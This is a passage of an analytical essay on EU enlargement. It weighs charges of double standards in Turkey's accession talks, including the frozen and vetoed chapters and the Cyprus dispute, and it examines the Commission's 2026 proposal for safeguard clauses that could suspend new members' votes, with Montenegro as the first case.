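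A stronger guarantee would have to limit what Bulgaria can do with its later votes. The members could declare the list of bilateral conditions closed and hand disagreements about history to an outside panel whose work would not affect the negotiating chapters. Experts have proposed putting the historians under UNESCO, or copying the commissions that Germany set up with France and Poland. The members could also decide the intermediate steps by qualified majority. Bulgaria would have to agree to all this, and it might if the amendment came into force first.

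The risk at ratification would remain, because no government can bind a future parliament or the voters in a referendum. The EU could therefore guarantee North Macedonia a fair hearing on each chapter, but not entry.

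## Double standards, with Turkey as the main case

Turkey and Croatia began accession talks on the same day, 3 October 2005. Croatia finished them in 2011 and joined on 1 July 2013, the expected entry date given in Türbedar's 2011 paper, *Croatia Receives Green Light for EU Membership*. Turkey has closed only one of the negotiating chapters.

Turkish leaders were complaining of discrimination before accession talks began. *Unpacking the Compliance Puzzle* (Saatçioğlu, 2010) quotes Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, as saying in December 2004, "No other country had to wait 41 years at the door". He was counting from the association agreement Turkey signed in 1963. Turkey did not apply for membership until 1987, but it had still waited a long time, 17 years, when he spoke.

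### When different treatment is a double standard

Different treatment is a double standard only if no reason for it would apply to both sides. A bank that wants more collateral for a loan of €10 million than for one of €10,000 has such a reason, because it would ask the small borrower for just as much if he wanted the larger loan. The manager's dislike of a customer's family would not be such a reason for asking that customer for more.

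The reason for treating two candidates differently must also fit the condition. When the talks began, Croatia had 4.4 million people and an income of €5,500 per person, while Turkey had 71 million people and an income of €3,000 per person, according to European Sources Online's *Croatia*. These differences matter a great deal for the EU's budget. *The EU's Rhetorical Entrapment in Enlargement Reconsidered*, a 2012 article, cites a Commission estimate that development aid for Turkey's regions would cost as much as aid for all ten countries that joined in 2004. But a country's size is irrelevant to whether its judges should be independent, so a fair comparison has to take the conditions one at a time.

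The EU also set a standard for itself when its leaders declared at Helsinki in 1999 that Turkey would join "on the basis of the same criteria" as other candidates. The European Council (2004) repeated this.

### Turkey's and Croatia's negotiating frameworks

At the same summit in December 2004, the leaders agreed on wording for all future negotiating frameworks. The first was Croatia's, adopted on 16 March 2005 according to the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Croatia* (2005). The members agreed on Turkey's, the European Union's *Negotiating Framework* (2005), on the day the talks opened.

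| Subject | Turkey | Croatia |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended talks | The goal is accession, but nobody can guarantee the outcome | The leaders prescribed the same wording for every candidate |
| If the candidate can't take on all the obligations | The EU must tie Turkey to its structures by "the strongest possible bond" | The leaders' wording again covered every candidate |
| Permanent safeguards | Possible, with migration, regional funds and farming named as examples | Possible |
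| The EU's capacity to absorb members | A "condition of membership", which the Commission monitors and the Council judges | A general consideration for all candidates |
| Budget | Talks can't end before the EU has settled its finances from 2014 | The leaders set this rule only for candidates whose entry would be costly |
| Special demands | Support for a settlement in Cyprus, normal relations with its government, and a customs union that includes it | Full cooperation with the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia |

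The complaint about open-ended talks is the weakest. Emerson (2004), in *Vade Mecum for the Next Enlargements of the European Union*, called the phrase "obviously true to the point of being banal", since any candidate can fail. There are better grounds for objecting to the words about a strong bond. Angela Merkel, then Germany's opposition leader, was campaigning to offer Turkey a "privileged partnership" in place of membership, and Austria's government liked the idea. Emerson thought that the strong-bond wording came out of bargaining over this proposal, and that Erdoğan would have refused a text that named it. So although the wording was the same for every candidate, the members chose it with Turkey in mind.

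Permanent safeguards would let existing members restrict, for example, the movement of Turkish workers for as long as they liked. Croatia's terms were similar on paper. The Commission's proposal for Croatia, reprinted in Scoop's *Croatia*, allowed safeguard clauses "in the interest of the Union", and IEMed's *EU Relations with Croatia in 2005* (2021) adds that the framework envisaged permanent ones. The clause also remained in use after the quarrel over Turkey. *Legal constraints on EU Member States as primary law makers* (Tezcan, 2015) compares Turkey's framework with those of Montenegro and Serbia. It finds little difference in substance, although Turkey's framework sets out the leaders' paragraph on permanent safeguards in full and the other two refer to it in a single sentence.

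But the members were more likely to use the clause against Turkey. Before the December 2004 summit, Olli Rehn, the incoming enlargement commissioner, announced that he would seek a provision to let the EU close its borders to Turkish workers indefinitely. Erdoğan replied that temporary limits were acceptable but permanent ones broke EU law. Tezcan and Emerson also question the legality of permanent limits. Turkey's size is a reason for a long transition, or for a limit that any member could impose if arrivals from any new member passed a set number, but it is a poor reason for a permanent restriction. Poland had about 38 million people when it joined in 2004, and the older members could keep its workers out for seven years at most.

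The two countries' terms did differ on absorption capacity. In 2004 the European Council had called it only "an important consideration" for all candidates. By October 2005 the members had made it a condition in Turkey's framework, and the Council would later decide whether it had been met. They had also added the words "including the absorption capacity of the Union" to the sentence about the Copenhagen criteria. A week before the talks, EUobserver's *Member states seek tougher text on Turkey talks* reported that this condition had become stronger and that Cyprus, France and Austria wanted the text tougher still. A year later, EU leaders assured other countries that absorption capacity was not a new criterion for joining.

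Egmont Institute's *The EU's capacity to absorb Turkey* cites this clause as evidence that Turkey's terms were more restrictive than those of earlier entrants. Defenders can answer that the idea dates from 1993, well before Turkey became a candidate, as CEP's *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026) points out. They can add that admitting Turkey's 71 million people would test the EU's institutions far more than admitting Croatia's 4.4 million. The difference in size is a good reason to study the EU's absorption capacity more carefully for Turkey, but it doesn't explain why the EU made that capacity a condition for Turkey alone, since Croatia would easily have met a general condition.

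### Where Croatia had it harder

The special demand made of Croatia delayed its talks. The members had planned to start on 17 March 2005, but they could not agree that Croatia was cooperating fully with the tribunal, which wanted a fugitive general, Ante Gotovina. So they adopted the framework and postponed the talks. On 3 October the tribunal's prosecutor reported full cooperation, although Gotovina was still free, and the Council of the European Union (2005) concluded that talks could begin. It also added a requirement of continued cooperation to the framework and warned that any lapse could lead to the talks being suspended. Spanish police caught Gotovina in the Canary Islands two months later.

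The EU opened accession talks with Turkey on the planned date, even though Turkey had refused to recognise a member state. It did so after finding that Turkey "sufficiently" met the political criteria, which was a looser test than it had used for earlier candidates.

Bargaining also partly explains the date. *Different Trajectories yet the Same Substance* (Balkır and Aknur, 2015) describes the start of Croatia's talks as "a classic case of trade-off bargaining", because Austria had made it a condition for agreeing to start Turkey's. Croatia may therefore have got a more generous verdict on 3 October than it would have on another day. Turkey had no comparable sponsor willing to hold up another country's talks.

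### The Cyprus vote of 2004

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup by supporters of union with Greece. Turkish troops still hold the northern third, where Turkish Cypriots run a state that only Turkey recognises. Greek Cypriots run the Republic of Cyprus, which every other EU member recognises as the government of the whole island.

On 24 April 2004, Greek and Turkish Cypriots voted separately on a United Nations plan to reunite Cyprus as a federation. Turkey's government supported the plan. About 65% of Turkish Cypriots voted yes, and about 76% of Greek Cypriots voted no, as their president had advised. The Republic of Cyprus still joined the EU on 1 May, with EU law suspended in the north. Membership gave the Greek Cypriot government a veto over Turkey's accession despite the no vote, while Turkish Cypriots remained isolated.

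The EU had given up its leverage over Greek Cypriots years earlier. In 1999 its leaders promised that Cyprus could join without a settlement, to avoid a Greek veto of the whole eastern enlargement. But at the same summit they linked Turkey's progress to the dispute. Saatçioğlu regards this as discrimination, because the EU asked Turkey to help resolve disputes that it had not required Greece or Cyprus to resolve before they joined.

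That part of the charge is sound, though the 2005 text requires less than critics sometimes suggest. Turkey has to give "continued support for efforts" to reach a settlement, as it did in 2004, and it can do so even if Greek Cypriots vote no again. The demand for normal relations with the Republic of Cyprus is harder to meet, because Turkey has always treated recognition as something to grant after a settlement.

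### The closed ports and the blocked chapters

Turkey has had a customs union with the EU since the end of 1995. When ten countries joined the EU in 2004, Turkey had to extend the arrangement to them, and it promised before the end of that December's summit to sign a protocol doing so. It signed in July 2005 but declared that this did not mean recognising Cyprus. It then kept its ports and airports closed to Cypriot ships and planes. Members of the European Parliament (2005) proposed a motion asking that accession talks wait until Turkey had clearly committed to carrying out the protocol, but the talks went ahead.

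In December 2006, with the ports still closed, the Council froze eight chapters. France and Cyprus later added blocks of their own.

| Who blocked | Chapters | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The Council, December 2006 | Goods; services; financial services; agriculture; fisheries; transport; customs union; external relations | Still frozen. No other chapter can close either until Turkey carries out the protocol |
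| France, 2007 | Economic and monetary policy; regional policy; budget; institutions; agriculture, which the Council had already frozen | The first three opened between 2013 and 2016 |
| Cyprus, 2009 | Workers; energy; judiciary and fundamental rights; justice, freedom and security; education and culture; foreign and defence policy | Still blocked |
| Nobody | Public procurement; competition; social policy | Turkey has not met the requirements for opening them |

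Turkey has opened 16 of its 35 chapters, and political decisions hold back another 15. Three depend on Turkey's own reforms, and the last, "other issues", comes up only at the end of the talks. Turkey closed its one chapter, on science and research, in June 2006, six months before the Council ruled out further closures. Since that decision, Turkey could not have closed another chapter even if it had fully adopted every EU law. Its total of one closed chapter, compared with 25 for Montenegro, therefore reflects the dispute over ports and is a poor measure of reform.

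The Council had a strong case for freezing eight chapters. Turkey was not honouring a treaty obligation it had signed, and the chapters mostly concern trade and transport. The negotiating framework had already listed customs-union duties among the things Turkey would be judged on. A country that shut its ports to Croatian or Polish ships could have expected similar treatment. The ban on closing other chapters is harsher, because it covers subjects unrelated to Cypriot shipping, such as science policy.

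Turkey answers that the EU broke its word first. Two days after the 2004 referendums, EU ministers said they were determined to end the isolation of the Turkish Cypriots. The Commission proposed direct trade with the north, but the Republic of Cyprus blocked the plan after joining the EU. Turkey has offered to open its ports if the isolation ends. Turkish Cypriots have good reason to feel cheated. But the trade plan had already stalled when Turkey signed the protocol in July 2005, and Turkey did not make the plan a condition of signing.

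The French blocks are much harder to defend, and are as clear a double standard as any the accession process has produced. President Nicolas Sarkozy's government blocked the chapters it considered directly linked to full membership because it did not want Turkey to become a member, although France had agreed two years earlier that accession was the shared objective. Turkey could lift the blocks only by persuading France to change its mind. France applied no such rule to Croatia, which opened all of these chapters.

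The French objection raises the suspicion that religion is the real obstacle. Erdoğan warned in 2004 that a refusal would show the EU to be "a Christian club". The Commission had itself listed Turkey's "cultural and religious characteristics" among the things that would make its accession different, and 76% of Austrians opposed opening talks. The EU does not apply a general religious test, since about half of Albania's people are Muslims and it has reached the closing stage of its talks. But Albania has fewer than three million people, and some politicians who accept a small Muslim country may still object to a large one. The objection to Turkey could be about its religion, its size or both, and public statements rarely separate the two.

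### Criticism of the courts while the chapter on courts stayed shut

Cyprus's vetoes cover the two chapters on the rule of law. Since about 2012 the EU has opened these chapters early and closed them late, so that candidates have as long as possible to build a record. Montenegro opened both in December 2013, and Serbia did in 2016. Turkey has never received formal opening requirements for either, because Cyprus will not let the process start. Meanwhile the Commission has criticised Turkey's courts in its annual reports, and in 2018 and 2019 it found "serious backsliding".

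Turkish officials complain that the EU blames Turkey for failing to reform while refusing to open the negotiating chapters that usually guide reform. An open chapter would give Turkey's government specific tasks and a reward for completing them, and it would give Turkish judges and lawyers a standard to hold the government to. The complaint is strongest for 2009 to about 2013, when Turkey was still changing its constitution and a detailed EU plan might have influenced the result.

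The EU replies that Turkey did not need to open a negotiating chapter to know what was wrong. In its 2005 negotiating framework, the EU had already asked Turkey to protect free expression and minority rights and to end torture. Turkey has also belonged to the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, since its early days, and the European Court of Human Rights has told Turkey in some detail what to do. In 2019 the court called for the release of Osman Kavala, a Turkish businessman and philanthropist. Turkey kept him in prison, and in 2022 a Turkish court sentenced him to life.

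Some of the Turkish government's actions were clearly a problem even without a benchmark to measure them against. After a failed military coup in July 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, including thousands of judges and prosecutors. In March 2025 police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's leading rival, days before his party chose him as its presidential candidate.

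Serbia's experience also suggests that the chapters would have achieved less than Turkish officials imply. Serbia has had both open for ten years, and its democracy has declined too. However, the Council, France and Cyprus blocked Turkey's chapters between 2006 and 2009, before the worst of Turkey's democratic decline. Turkey's later conduct justifies keeping it out now, but it can't have been the reason for those decisions.

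### Whether the EU rewarded democracy consistently

Frank Schimmelfennig, a political scientist who studies enlargement, tested the charge of a double standard in 2008. If the EU has a single standard, more democratic countries should advance further. He compared Turkey, Croatia and Serbia using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. According to Saatçioğlu, he concluded that the EU's decisions followed the candidates' democratic records rather than its own worries about cost or culture.

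Saatçioğlu objects that the ratings cover only part of what the EU requires, and says a proper test would score each country against the Commission's own reports. She also thinks that to be consistent, the EU must set the same conditions for every candidate as well as reward equal compliance equally. A study that looks only at rewards can miss a difference in the conditions.

In 2005, Freedom House rated Croatia 2 for both political rights and civil liberties and Turkey 3 for both, on a scale from 1 (most free) to 7, so opening talks with both countries on the same day was hardly unfair to Turkey. But Turkey's ratings were the same in 2006, when the Council froze its chapters. Schimmelfennig's conclusion fits the large decisions better than it fits what happened to individual chapters afterwards.

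There is a similar disagreement about why the EU opened talks. Schimmelfennig thought that opponents of Turkish membership were trapped by their own rhetoric. They had promised talks to any country that met the democratic criteria, so they could not refuse on grounds of culture or money without looking dishonest. *The EU's Rhetorical Entrapment* replies that the strict terms show the members bargaining over their interests. These accounts are compatible, because the promise may have led the EU to open talks while national interests shaped the terms.

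The EU's treatment of Romania gives Turkey another reason to complain. The summit that told Turkey to bring six more laws into force before talks could start also confirmed that Romania had finished its accession talks. Emerson wrote at the time that many people thought the EU had been lenient with Romania on the political criteria, and that weaknesses the European Parliament had criticised over the past year could hardly have disappeared in a few months. He expected later candidates to ask why they should do better. The EU later tightened the process, but that did not satisfy a candidate that was already waiting.

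### Ukraine, Moldova and the Balkan candidates

Like Turkey, Balkan governments have said that other countries jumped the queue. They said so in 2022, when Ukraine and Moldova became candidates within four months of applying.

| Country | Applied | Months until it became a candidate | Months until talks formally began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | February 2022 | 4 | 28 |
| Moldova | March 2022 | 4 | 28 |
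| Montenegro | December 2008 | 24 | 42 |
| Serbia | December 2009 | 26 | 49 |
| Albania | April 2009 | 62 | 159 |
| North Macedonia | March 2004 | 21 | 220 |
| Turkey | April 1987 | 152 | 222 |

On these dates the EU treated Ukraine and Moldova better than all four Balkan countries, and differences in readiness are too small to explain the gap. North Macedonia had prepared for much longer than either Ukraine or Moldova. The order of conditions and rewards differed too. In 2019 the Commission gave Bosnia and Herzegovina 14 priorities without yet recommending it as a candidate, while in 2022 it recommended Ukraine at once and attached seven steps to take afterwards.

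The EU's reason was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It wanted to show that Ukraine had a future in Europe, and it worried that Moldova might be next. That reason would apply to any candidate under attack, so it can justify an early promise but not accepting weaker courts when the country joins. Bosnia became a candidate six months after Ukraine, having done little of what the Commission had asked, which suggests that the members saw the comparison. Hungary then kept the favoured countries' chapters shut for two years, so they faced the same kind of trouble as other candidates.

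The table also qualifies Erdoğan's complaint. Turkey waited longer than anyone for candidate status, but North Macedonia waited almost exactly as long as Turkey between applying and starting talks. North Macedonia is a small, mostly Christian country, and its disputes with Greece and Bulgaria had nothing to do with absorption capacity. A long wait can therefore result from disputes with neighbouring member states, as Turkey's partly did.

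### Reforms without much hope of membership

Turkey at first kept reforming, though one would expect a country that feels cheated to stop. Saatçioğlu studied the years 2002 to 2009 under Erdoğan's party, the AKP, which has Islamist roots. She scored 28 EU documents from 0 to 4 by how clearly they tied Turkey's progress to democratic reform. Any mention of Cyprus, border disputes or absorption capacity scored zero and lowered the average. The score for 2003, for example, was 1.08. She scored Turkey's legislation on a separate 0-to-4 scale.

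Between 2002 and 2005 the EU's promise became steadily less credible on this measure, but Turkish reforms kept increasing. They declined in 2006 and then stagnated. Saatçioğlu concludes that the AKP was reforming for its own reasons. Voters wanted the economic benefits of membership. Religious supporters hoped the EU would press Turkey to lift its ban on headscarves in universities. The party also wanted European protection from the army and the high courts, which had removed an earlier Islamist party from power.

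The second of these motives weakened in November 2005, when the European Court of Human Rights upheld the headscarf ban. The third brought results in 2008, when prosecutors tried to close down the AKP and the EU spoke up for it. The Constitutional Court did not close the party.

Saatçioğlu's evidence for domestic motives is good, but the scores may understate the EU's influence. A document that promised talks by a certain date and also mentioned three disputes would score only 0.75, though a government might care far more about the date. EU leaders had promised in 2002 to open talks "without delay" if Turkey met the political criteria by December 2004. Reforms increased as the talks came closer, and slowed after Turkey had secured them and the next reward, membership, looked remote, as one would expect if Turkey's government did respond to credible promises. Saatçioğlu also grants that the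 Turkish public believed in the promise until about 2005, and that the AKP was responding to the public. She counted laws passed, not laws enforced, so the reforms may have been shallower than the scores suggest.

Turkish public support for joining fell soon afterwards. In the German Marshall Fund's *Transatlantic Trends* surveys, 73% of Turks said in 2004 that joining the EU would be a good thing, and 38% said so in 2010. In those years the EU froze chapters of the accession talks, and France and Cyprus used their vetoes. But Turkey's economy also grew quickly and the euro area fell into crisis, so resentment can't explain the whole decline. In 2010 Abdullah Gül, by then Turkey's president, said that politicians had lost their enthusiasm too, partly because of the obstacles the EU had raised.

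Didem Buhari, a scholar of Turkey's relations with the EU, found that reform in Turkey depends on whether people see a demand as globally legitimate. If that is right, the EU gets further with a demand that the United Nations or the Council of Europe would also make, such as ending torture, than with one that looks like a member's private interest, such as a demand over Cyprus. Mixing the two makes reform harder, because its opponents can answer the demand about torture by pointing to Cyprus.

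The charge that the EU discriminated against Turkey was partly true, but Erdoğan's governments often used it to deflect criticism that was also true. In 2002 Erdoğan said that Turkey would meet the criteria "whether [the EU] accept[s] us or not", since they were good for its people. If his governments had believed this, they would have kept the courts independent after the EU froze negotiating chapters.

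### Leniency toward Turkey

The EU has sometimes bent its rules in Turkey's favour. In 2015 more than 850,000 people crossed from Turkey to Greece by sea, and EU leaders needed Erdoğan's help to reduce the number. The Commission held back a critical report on Turkey until after the country's November election. As part of the bargaining over migration, France let two negotiating chapters it had blocked go ahead, and they opened in December 2015 and June 2016. Turkey's democratic record was getting worse at the time.

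*Framing conditionality in times of crisis* (Gürkan, Atikcan and Christou, 2026) helps explain how double standards arise. It analyses about 7,000 statements from official EU documents on Turkey between 2014 and 2024. The Commission and the European Parliament stressed democracy, the rule of law and human rights. The European Council, where the heads of government sit, more often put security, migration and geopolitics first. All three wanted to combine penalties with continued cooperation.

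The European statements about democracy came from different institutions and each may have been sincere, though a Turkish listener could conclude otherwise. The EU tends to judge Turkey by what the EU needs at the time, more than out of bias against it. This hurt Turkey when voters feared Turkish workers and helped its government when they feared refugees, but it did not help Turkish journalists or judges in either case.

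The members have also spared Turkey the penalty in its negotiating framework, which allows the Council to suspend the talks by qualified majority if there is a serious and persistent breach of democratic principles. The European Parliament called for suspension in 2017 and 2019. The Council has never formally suspended the talks, although they have been at a standstill since 2018.

### Turkey in the 2026 review

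The Commission's annual review of 4 November 2026 put Turkey near the bottom. Euronews' *EU tying enlargement to strategic alignment* (2026) reported that the EU is increasingly linking enlargement to foreign policy as well as democracy, and that this left Serbia, Georgia and Turkey with "the lowest scores and signs of backsliding".

Turkey's negotiating framework has required it since 2005 to align its policies with the EU's step by step, though the EU began to emphasise foreign policy only later. Turkey has not joined the EU's sanctions on Russia. It can hardly call the requirement a special burden, because the same refusal has counted against Serbia. The older complaint still has some force, since Cyprus is blocking the chapter on foreign and defence policy along with five others. Aligning closely with the EU also doesn't guarantee progress, as North Macedonia has found.

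Even if Cyprus lifted its vetoes, the state of Turkey's courts would keep the country out of the EU, and members could justify that without a double standard. But a future Turkish government that freed its political prisoners and restored its judges' independence would still face most of the old obstacles. It would have to open its ports to Cypriot ships before closing any negotiating chapter, and it would need Cyprus's consent for the chapters on the courts. At the end, the Council would have to decide whether the EU could absorb Turkey.

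## Unequal terms after entry: the fear of second-class membership

Most of the conditions that candidates complain about end when a country joins. In October 2026 the Commission proposed one that would start when a country joined and last for 15 years. If a new member broke the EU's basic rules during that time, the other members could suspend its vote more easily than they can suspend one another's.

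### Delayed rights and less secure rights

Second-class membership is formal membership with fewer rights than existing members hold. Nearly every new member has started with some disadvantage, but many of these disadvantages only delayed equal treatment. Farmers in Poland and the other eastern countries that joined in 2004 began with a quarter of the EU's normal direct payments, and the share rose in steps until it reached the full rate in 2013. The timetable was in the accession treaty, so no older member had to approve the increases.

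The limits on workers from these countries also lapsed automatically, after seven years at most. The Commission's special monitoring of Bulgaria and Romania, which began when they joined in 2007, formally ended only in 2023.

A delay is more serious if the older members have to agree to end it. Bulgaria and Romania did not fully enter the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks, until 2025, 18 years after joining the EU. They waited that long mainly because a few members kept refusing to admit them.

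It also matters which right a country lacks. A member whose citizens can't yet work in Germany can still vote on the next EU budget, but a member without a vote has much less power to defend any of its interests.

A safeguard clause is harder to classify. A country that joins under one has the same rights as the other members on its first day and may keep them all. But it holds them less securely, much as an employee on probation may earn the same as her colleagues but is easier to dismiss.

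### What the Commission proposed

The Commission presented its plan on 6 October 2026. The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) points out that the plan is not legally binding. The clauses would bind a country only once they were in its accession treaty.

Past accession treaties included safeguards that let the EU restrict a new member's part in the single market, or in cooperation between courts, if that member failed to apply the rules. The EU had to use them within three years of entry. *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to lengthen that period and add an "institutional safeguard" against "serious backsliding". Under the new safeguard, a country could lose its votes in the Council in the worst cases.

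*Wider Always Meant Unequal* (Díez Sánchez, 2026) explains that a country could trigger the new safeguard by seriously breaching the EU's founding values, such as democracy and the rule of law, or the duty of "sincere cooperation", which requires members to help the EU carry out its tasks and not to endanger its aims. The other members could then suspend the country's votes and freeze its EU funds.

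For existing members, the nearest equivalent is Article 7 of the EU Treaty.

| | Existing members, under Article 7 | New members, under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious and persistent breach of EU values | A serious breach of EU values or of sincere cooperation |
| Who decides | All the other heads of state or government must agree that the breach exists; ministers can then suspend rights by qualified majority | The other member governments, with a lower threshold |
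| What they can suspend | Rights under the Treaties, including votes in the Council | Votes in the Council, and EU funds |
| How long the procedure is available | Always | The first 15 years |

The difference over money is smaller than it appears in the table. A 2020 regulation already lets ministers freeze any member's EU funds by qualified majority if breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. The main inequality is therefore how easily a country can lose its vote.

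Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, calls the institutional safeguard an Article 7 procedure "at a discount" and argues that it violates the equality of member states and of their citizens. He also doubts that it is lawful. Article 49 allows an accession treaty to make the "adjustments" to the EU Treaties that a country's entry requires, such as giving it seats in the European Parliament, but a new way of taking away votes seems to go well beyond that.

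Díez Sánchez replies that the plan would not create a fundamentally new legal situation. Enlargement has always produced lasting inequalities between older and newer members, and the EU's Court of Justice has endorsed some of them. In 2007, for example, the Court rejected Poland's challenge to the lower farm payments. But Poland kept its vote throughout, and its payments rose on a fixed timetable. The ruling is therefore good evidence that the EU may lawfully treat new members differently for a time, but weaker evidence that it may do so on voting rights.

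The plan also includes an inequality that doesn't depend on misconduct. The Commission proposed "targeted arrangements" for Ukraine that would "significantly limit" farm support and market access for sensitive farm products. Ukraine has a very large farming sector, which is a reason for special terms. The limits will resemble the delays of 2004 if they end on a fixed date, but otherwise Ukrainian farmers will have second-class terms however well their government behaves.

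### Why existing members want protection

The members worry most that another country might follow Hungary's path. Hungary joined in 2004 with no special monitoring, because the EU assumed that a country that had met the membership criteria would keep meeting them. After Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, he weakened the independence of the courts and the media.

*Enforcement, Incentives, and the Missing Link* (Marović and Barbullushi, 2026) describes how the EU tried to respond. The European Parliament triggered Article 7 against Hungary in 2018, but the procedure stalled in the Council because sanctions would have needed unanimity. Hungary needed only one ally to block them, and for years it had one in Poland's nationalist government. Hungary made narrow reforms to its courts only after the EU began freezing a large amount of money in 2022. By then, the government already controlled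 many of the institutions meant to check it.

Marović and Barbullushi conclude that monitoring rarely changes a government's behaviour unless money depends on the result. Their other cases mostly support this. In Croatia, reforms that unlock EU funds have moved forward, while those affecting the media and prosecutors have slowed or stalled. But money alone isn't enough. The EU suspended funds in 2008–2009 while monitoring Bulgaria and Romania. Romania strengthened its anti-corruption bodies, which had support at home, while Bulgaria still failed to curb high-level corruption.

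None of this evidence concerns votes, because the EU has never suspended a member's vote. The case for suspending one is that it would protect the other members even if the government's conduct didn't change, whereas freezing funds is meant to change that conduct. Freezing Hungary's money didn't stop it from holding up Ukraine's accession talks for two years.

Safeguards may also make it easier for candidates to join. Reuters' *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members* (2026) reported that the Commission was trying to reassure existing members about the political and economic downsides of enlargement. Suppose a member government values Montenegro's entry at 5, but sees a 10% chance that a future Montenegrin government will do damage worth 100. The expected damage is 10, so the member government prefers to keep Montenegro out. If a safeguard would prevent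 60% of the damage, the expected damage falls to 4, and the member government can agree to let Montenegro join.

A candidate that intends to keep its courts independent gives up little by accepting such a clause. It may even gain, since accepting shows confidence in its own reforms. But this holds only if the members use the clause only against governments that have backslid. If they might also use it to win an unrelated dispute, even an honest government has reason to fear it.

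### Montenegro as the first test

Montenegro would be the first country to join under the new safeguards. In November it learned that it could not negotiate them, according to Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026). In its other talks, it could at least ask for transitional arrangements.

The EU has a weaker case for refusing to negotiate the safeguard than the acquis, because existing members live under the acquis themselves and the safeguard would bind only newcomers. The members are also writing it while Montenegro waits, as the Six wrote the fisheries policy in 1970 while applicants waited. It came late, after Montenegro had negotiated for 14 years and closed 18 of its 33 chapters. Montenegro's negotiating framework has allowed for safeguards since 2012, but the wording it refers to doesn't mention votes.

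Montenegro could refuse to sign the treaty, but that is very unlikely. Its officials expect it to join by 2028, and its leaders have tried to influence the terms by saying publicly what they could accept.

Before the Commission published its plan, Montenegro's ambassador asked for objective criteria, as Euronews' *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says* (2026) reported in July. When the plan came out, Prime Minister Milojko Spajić welcomed it because it did not abolish or limit new members' vetoes. Federalna's *Spajić pozdravio prijedlog Evropske komisije* (2026) quotes him as saying that full membership includes the right to decide. He added that Montenegro stood behind its reforms and so did not fear protective mechanisms, provided they were clearly defined and proportionate.

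The president, Jakov Milatović, sounded more worried. In December he said joining without voting rights was "off the table", according to Euronews' *EU voting restrictions could open Pandora's box, Montenegro president says* (2026). He and Spajić don't necessarily disagree, because the Commission's plan would give Montenegro a vote from the start and let the other members suspend it only after a serious breach. A treaty that precisely defined the grounds for suspension could satisfy the president, the prime minister and the ambassador.

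But Spajić may have been too optimistic about the veto. A country can't veto anything if the others have suspended its votes. One of the proposed triggers is a breach of sincere cooperation, so if a new member repeatedly blocked decisions, the others might call its vetoes a breach. It could answer that using a right under the Treaties can't break the Treaties. Unless the clause settled this explicitly, a small country might hesitate to use its veto in its first 15 years.

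Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, denied that the Commission wanted second-class membership. Presenting the plan, she said that all members, including newcomers, would have equal rights. Candidates must meet very high standards on the rule of law, she said, and the EU had learned from experience to make sure they kept meeting them after joining. She added that the EU was protecting itself and would follow clear procedures. Newcomers would have equal rights on the day they joined, but if Montenegro and an older member later committed the same breach, Montenegro could lose its vote through a much easier procedure.

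Candidates also worry that the safeguards could be used for political pressure, according to Euronews' *EU hopefuls fear new safeguard plans could create second-class members* (2026). Montenegro's relations with Croatia show why. Croatia wants the naval training ship *Jadran*, compensation for Croats held at the wartime camp at Morinj, and military property that its foreign minister values at more than $2.7 billion. Milatović called the property claim unrealistic and has since asked for international arbitration if border talks fail.

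If these disputes outlast the accession talks, Croatia will be one of the governments that decide whether Montenegro keeps its vote. If suspending that vote needs a majority, this is less dangerous than Croatia's present power to block chapters, because Croatia would have to persuade many other governments. It could still pressure Montenegro with an accusation if the rules made it easy to start proceedings.

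### What the members had agreed by December

The members' ambassadors began discussing the clauses in late October. Because Montenegro's talks were so far along, they focused on whether the Commission's plan was a "credible basis" for its treaty (The New Union Post, *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions*, 2026). An informal Commission paper with draft legal texts was circulating by 30 October (The New Union Post, *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work*, 2026).

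In mid-November Ireland, then holding the Council's rotating presidency, suggested a ten-year probation period that could be extended by five years. Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026) reported that members were still split on whether to suspend votes at all, how to trigger the measures and how to handle monitoring before entry. By 7 December they were close to a deal to allow vote suspensions for serious breaches, according to Euronews' *EU nears deal on 'anti-Orbán' safeguards for future members* (2026). Montenegro's treaty would then set the precedent for later entrants.

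The Irish compromise would help Montenegro because the probation clause would lapse after ten years unless the members extended it, though the longest possible probation would still be 15 years. How much this helps depends on how many members must agree to an extension. One friendly government could end Montenegro's probation at ten years if an extension needed unanimity, but the members might extend it as a matter of routine if a simple majority were enough.

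### What would make the clauses fair

People in candidate countries have accepted the idea of safeguards, so the argument is mostly about their design. Barbullushi and Marović, a former Montenegrin minister for European affairs, want stronger enforcement than the EU has now, but they would limit safeguards to a narrow core, chiefly the independence of institutions and how well they work in practice. They want objective criteria for using the safeguards, a qualified-majority vote to apply them, and a ban on permanent forms of lesser membership. In a later brief for BiEPAG, *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro’s EU Accession Treaty* (2026), Marović again sought to reassure existing members without creating "a prolonged second-tier form of membership".

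A government should be able to tell in advance what would cost it its vote. "Serious backsliding" is too vague for that, and "sincere cooperation" is even vaguer. A treaty could instead list specific events, such as dismissing judges before their terms end or ignoring a final court ruling for more than six months. But a government could backslide while avoiding everything on the list. Marović and Barbullushi themselves found that narrow benchmarks in Bulgaria and Romania encouraged box-ticking. Hungary's government often defended a disputed law by pointing to a similar one in another member state, although the laws did more damage in combination. So it would be better to use listed events to open a case, and then have someone judge the country's institutions as a whole.

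**Independent review.** The other governments are poorly placed to judge a breach alone, because some will have disputes with the accused country and others will be its allies. The Court of Justice could decide whether a serious breach had occurred, and the governments could then decide how to respond. This would also protect existing members, because a newcomer's allies could no longer deny an obvious breach. Under Article 7, the Court can check only whether the governments followed the procedure, so a full review would give Montenegro a protection that older members lack. That seems reasonable if Montenegro is also to be easier to punish. However, court cases are slow, and a government can do a lot of harm in two years. Freezing funds during the case would reduce this problem.

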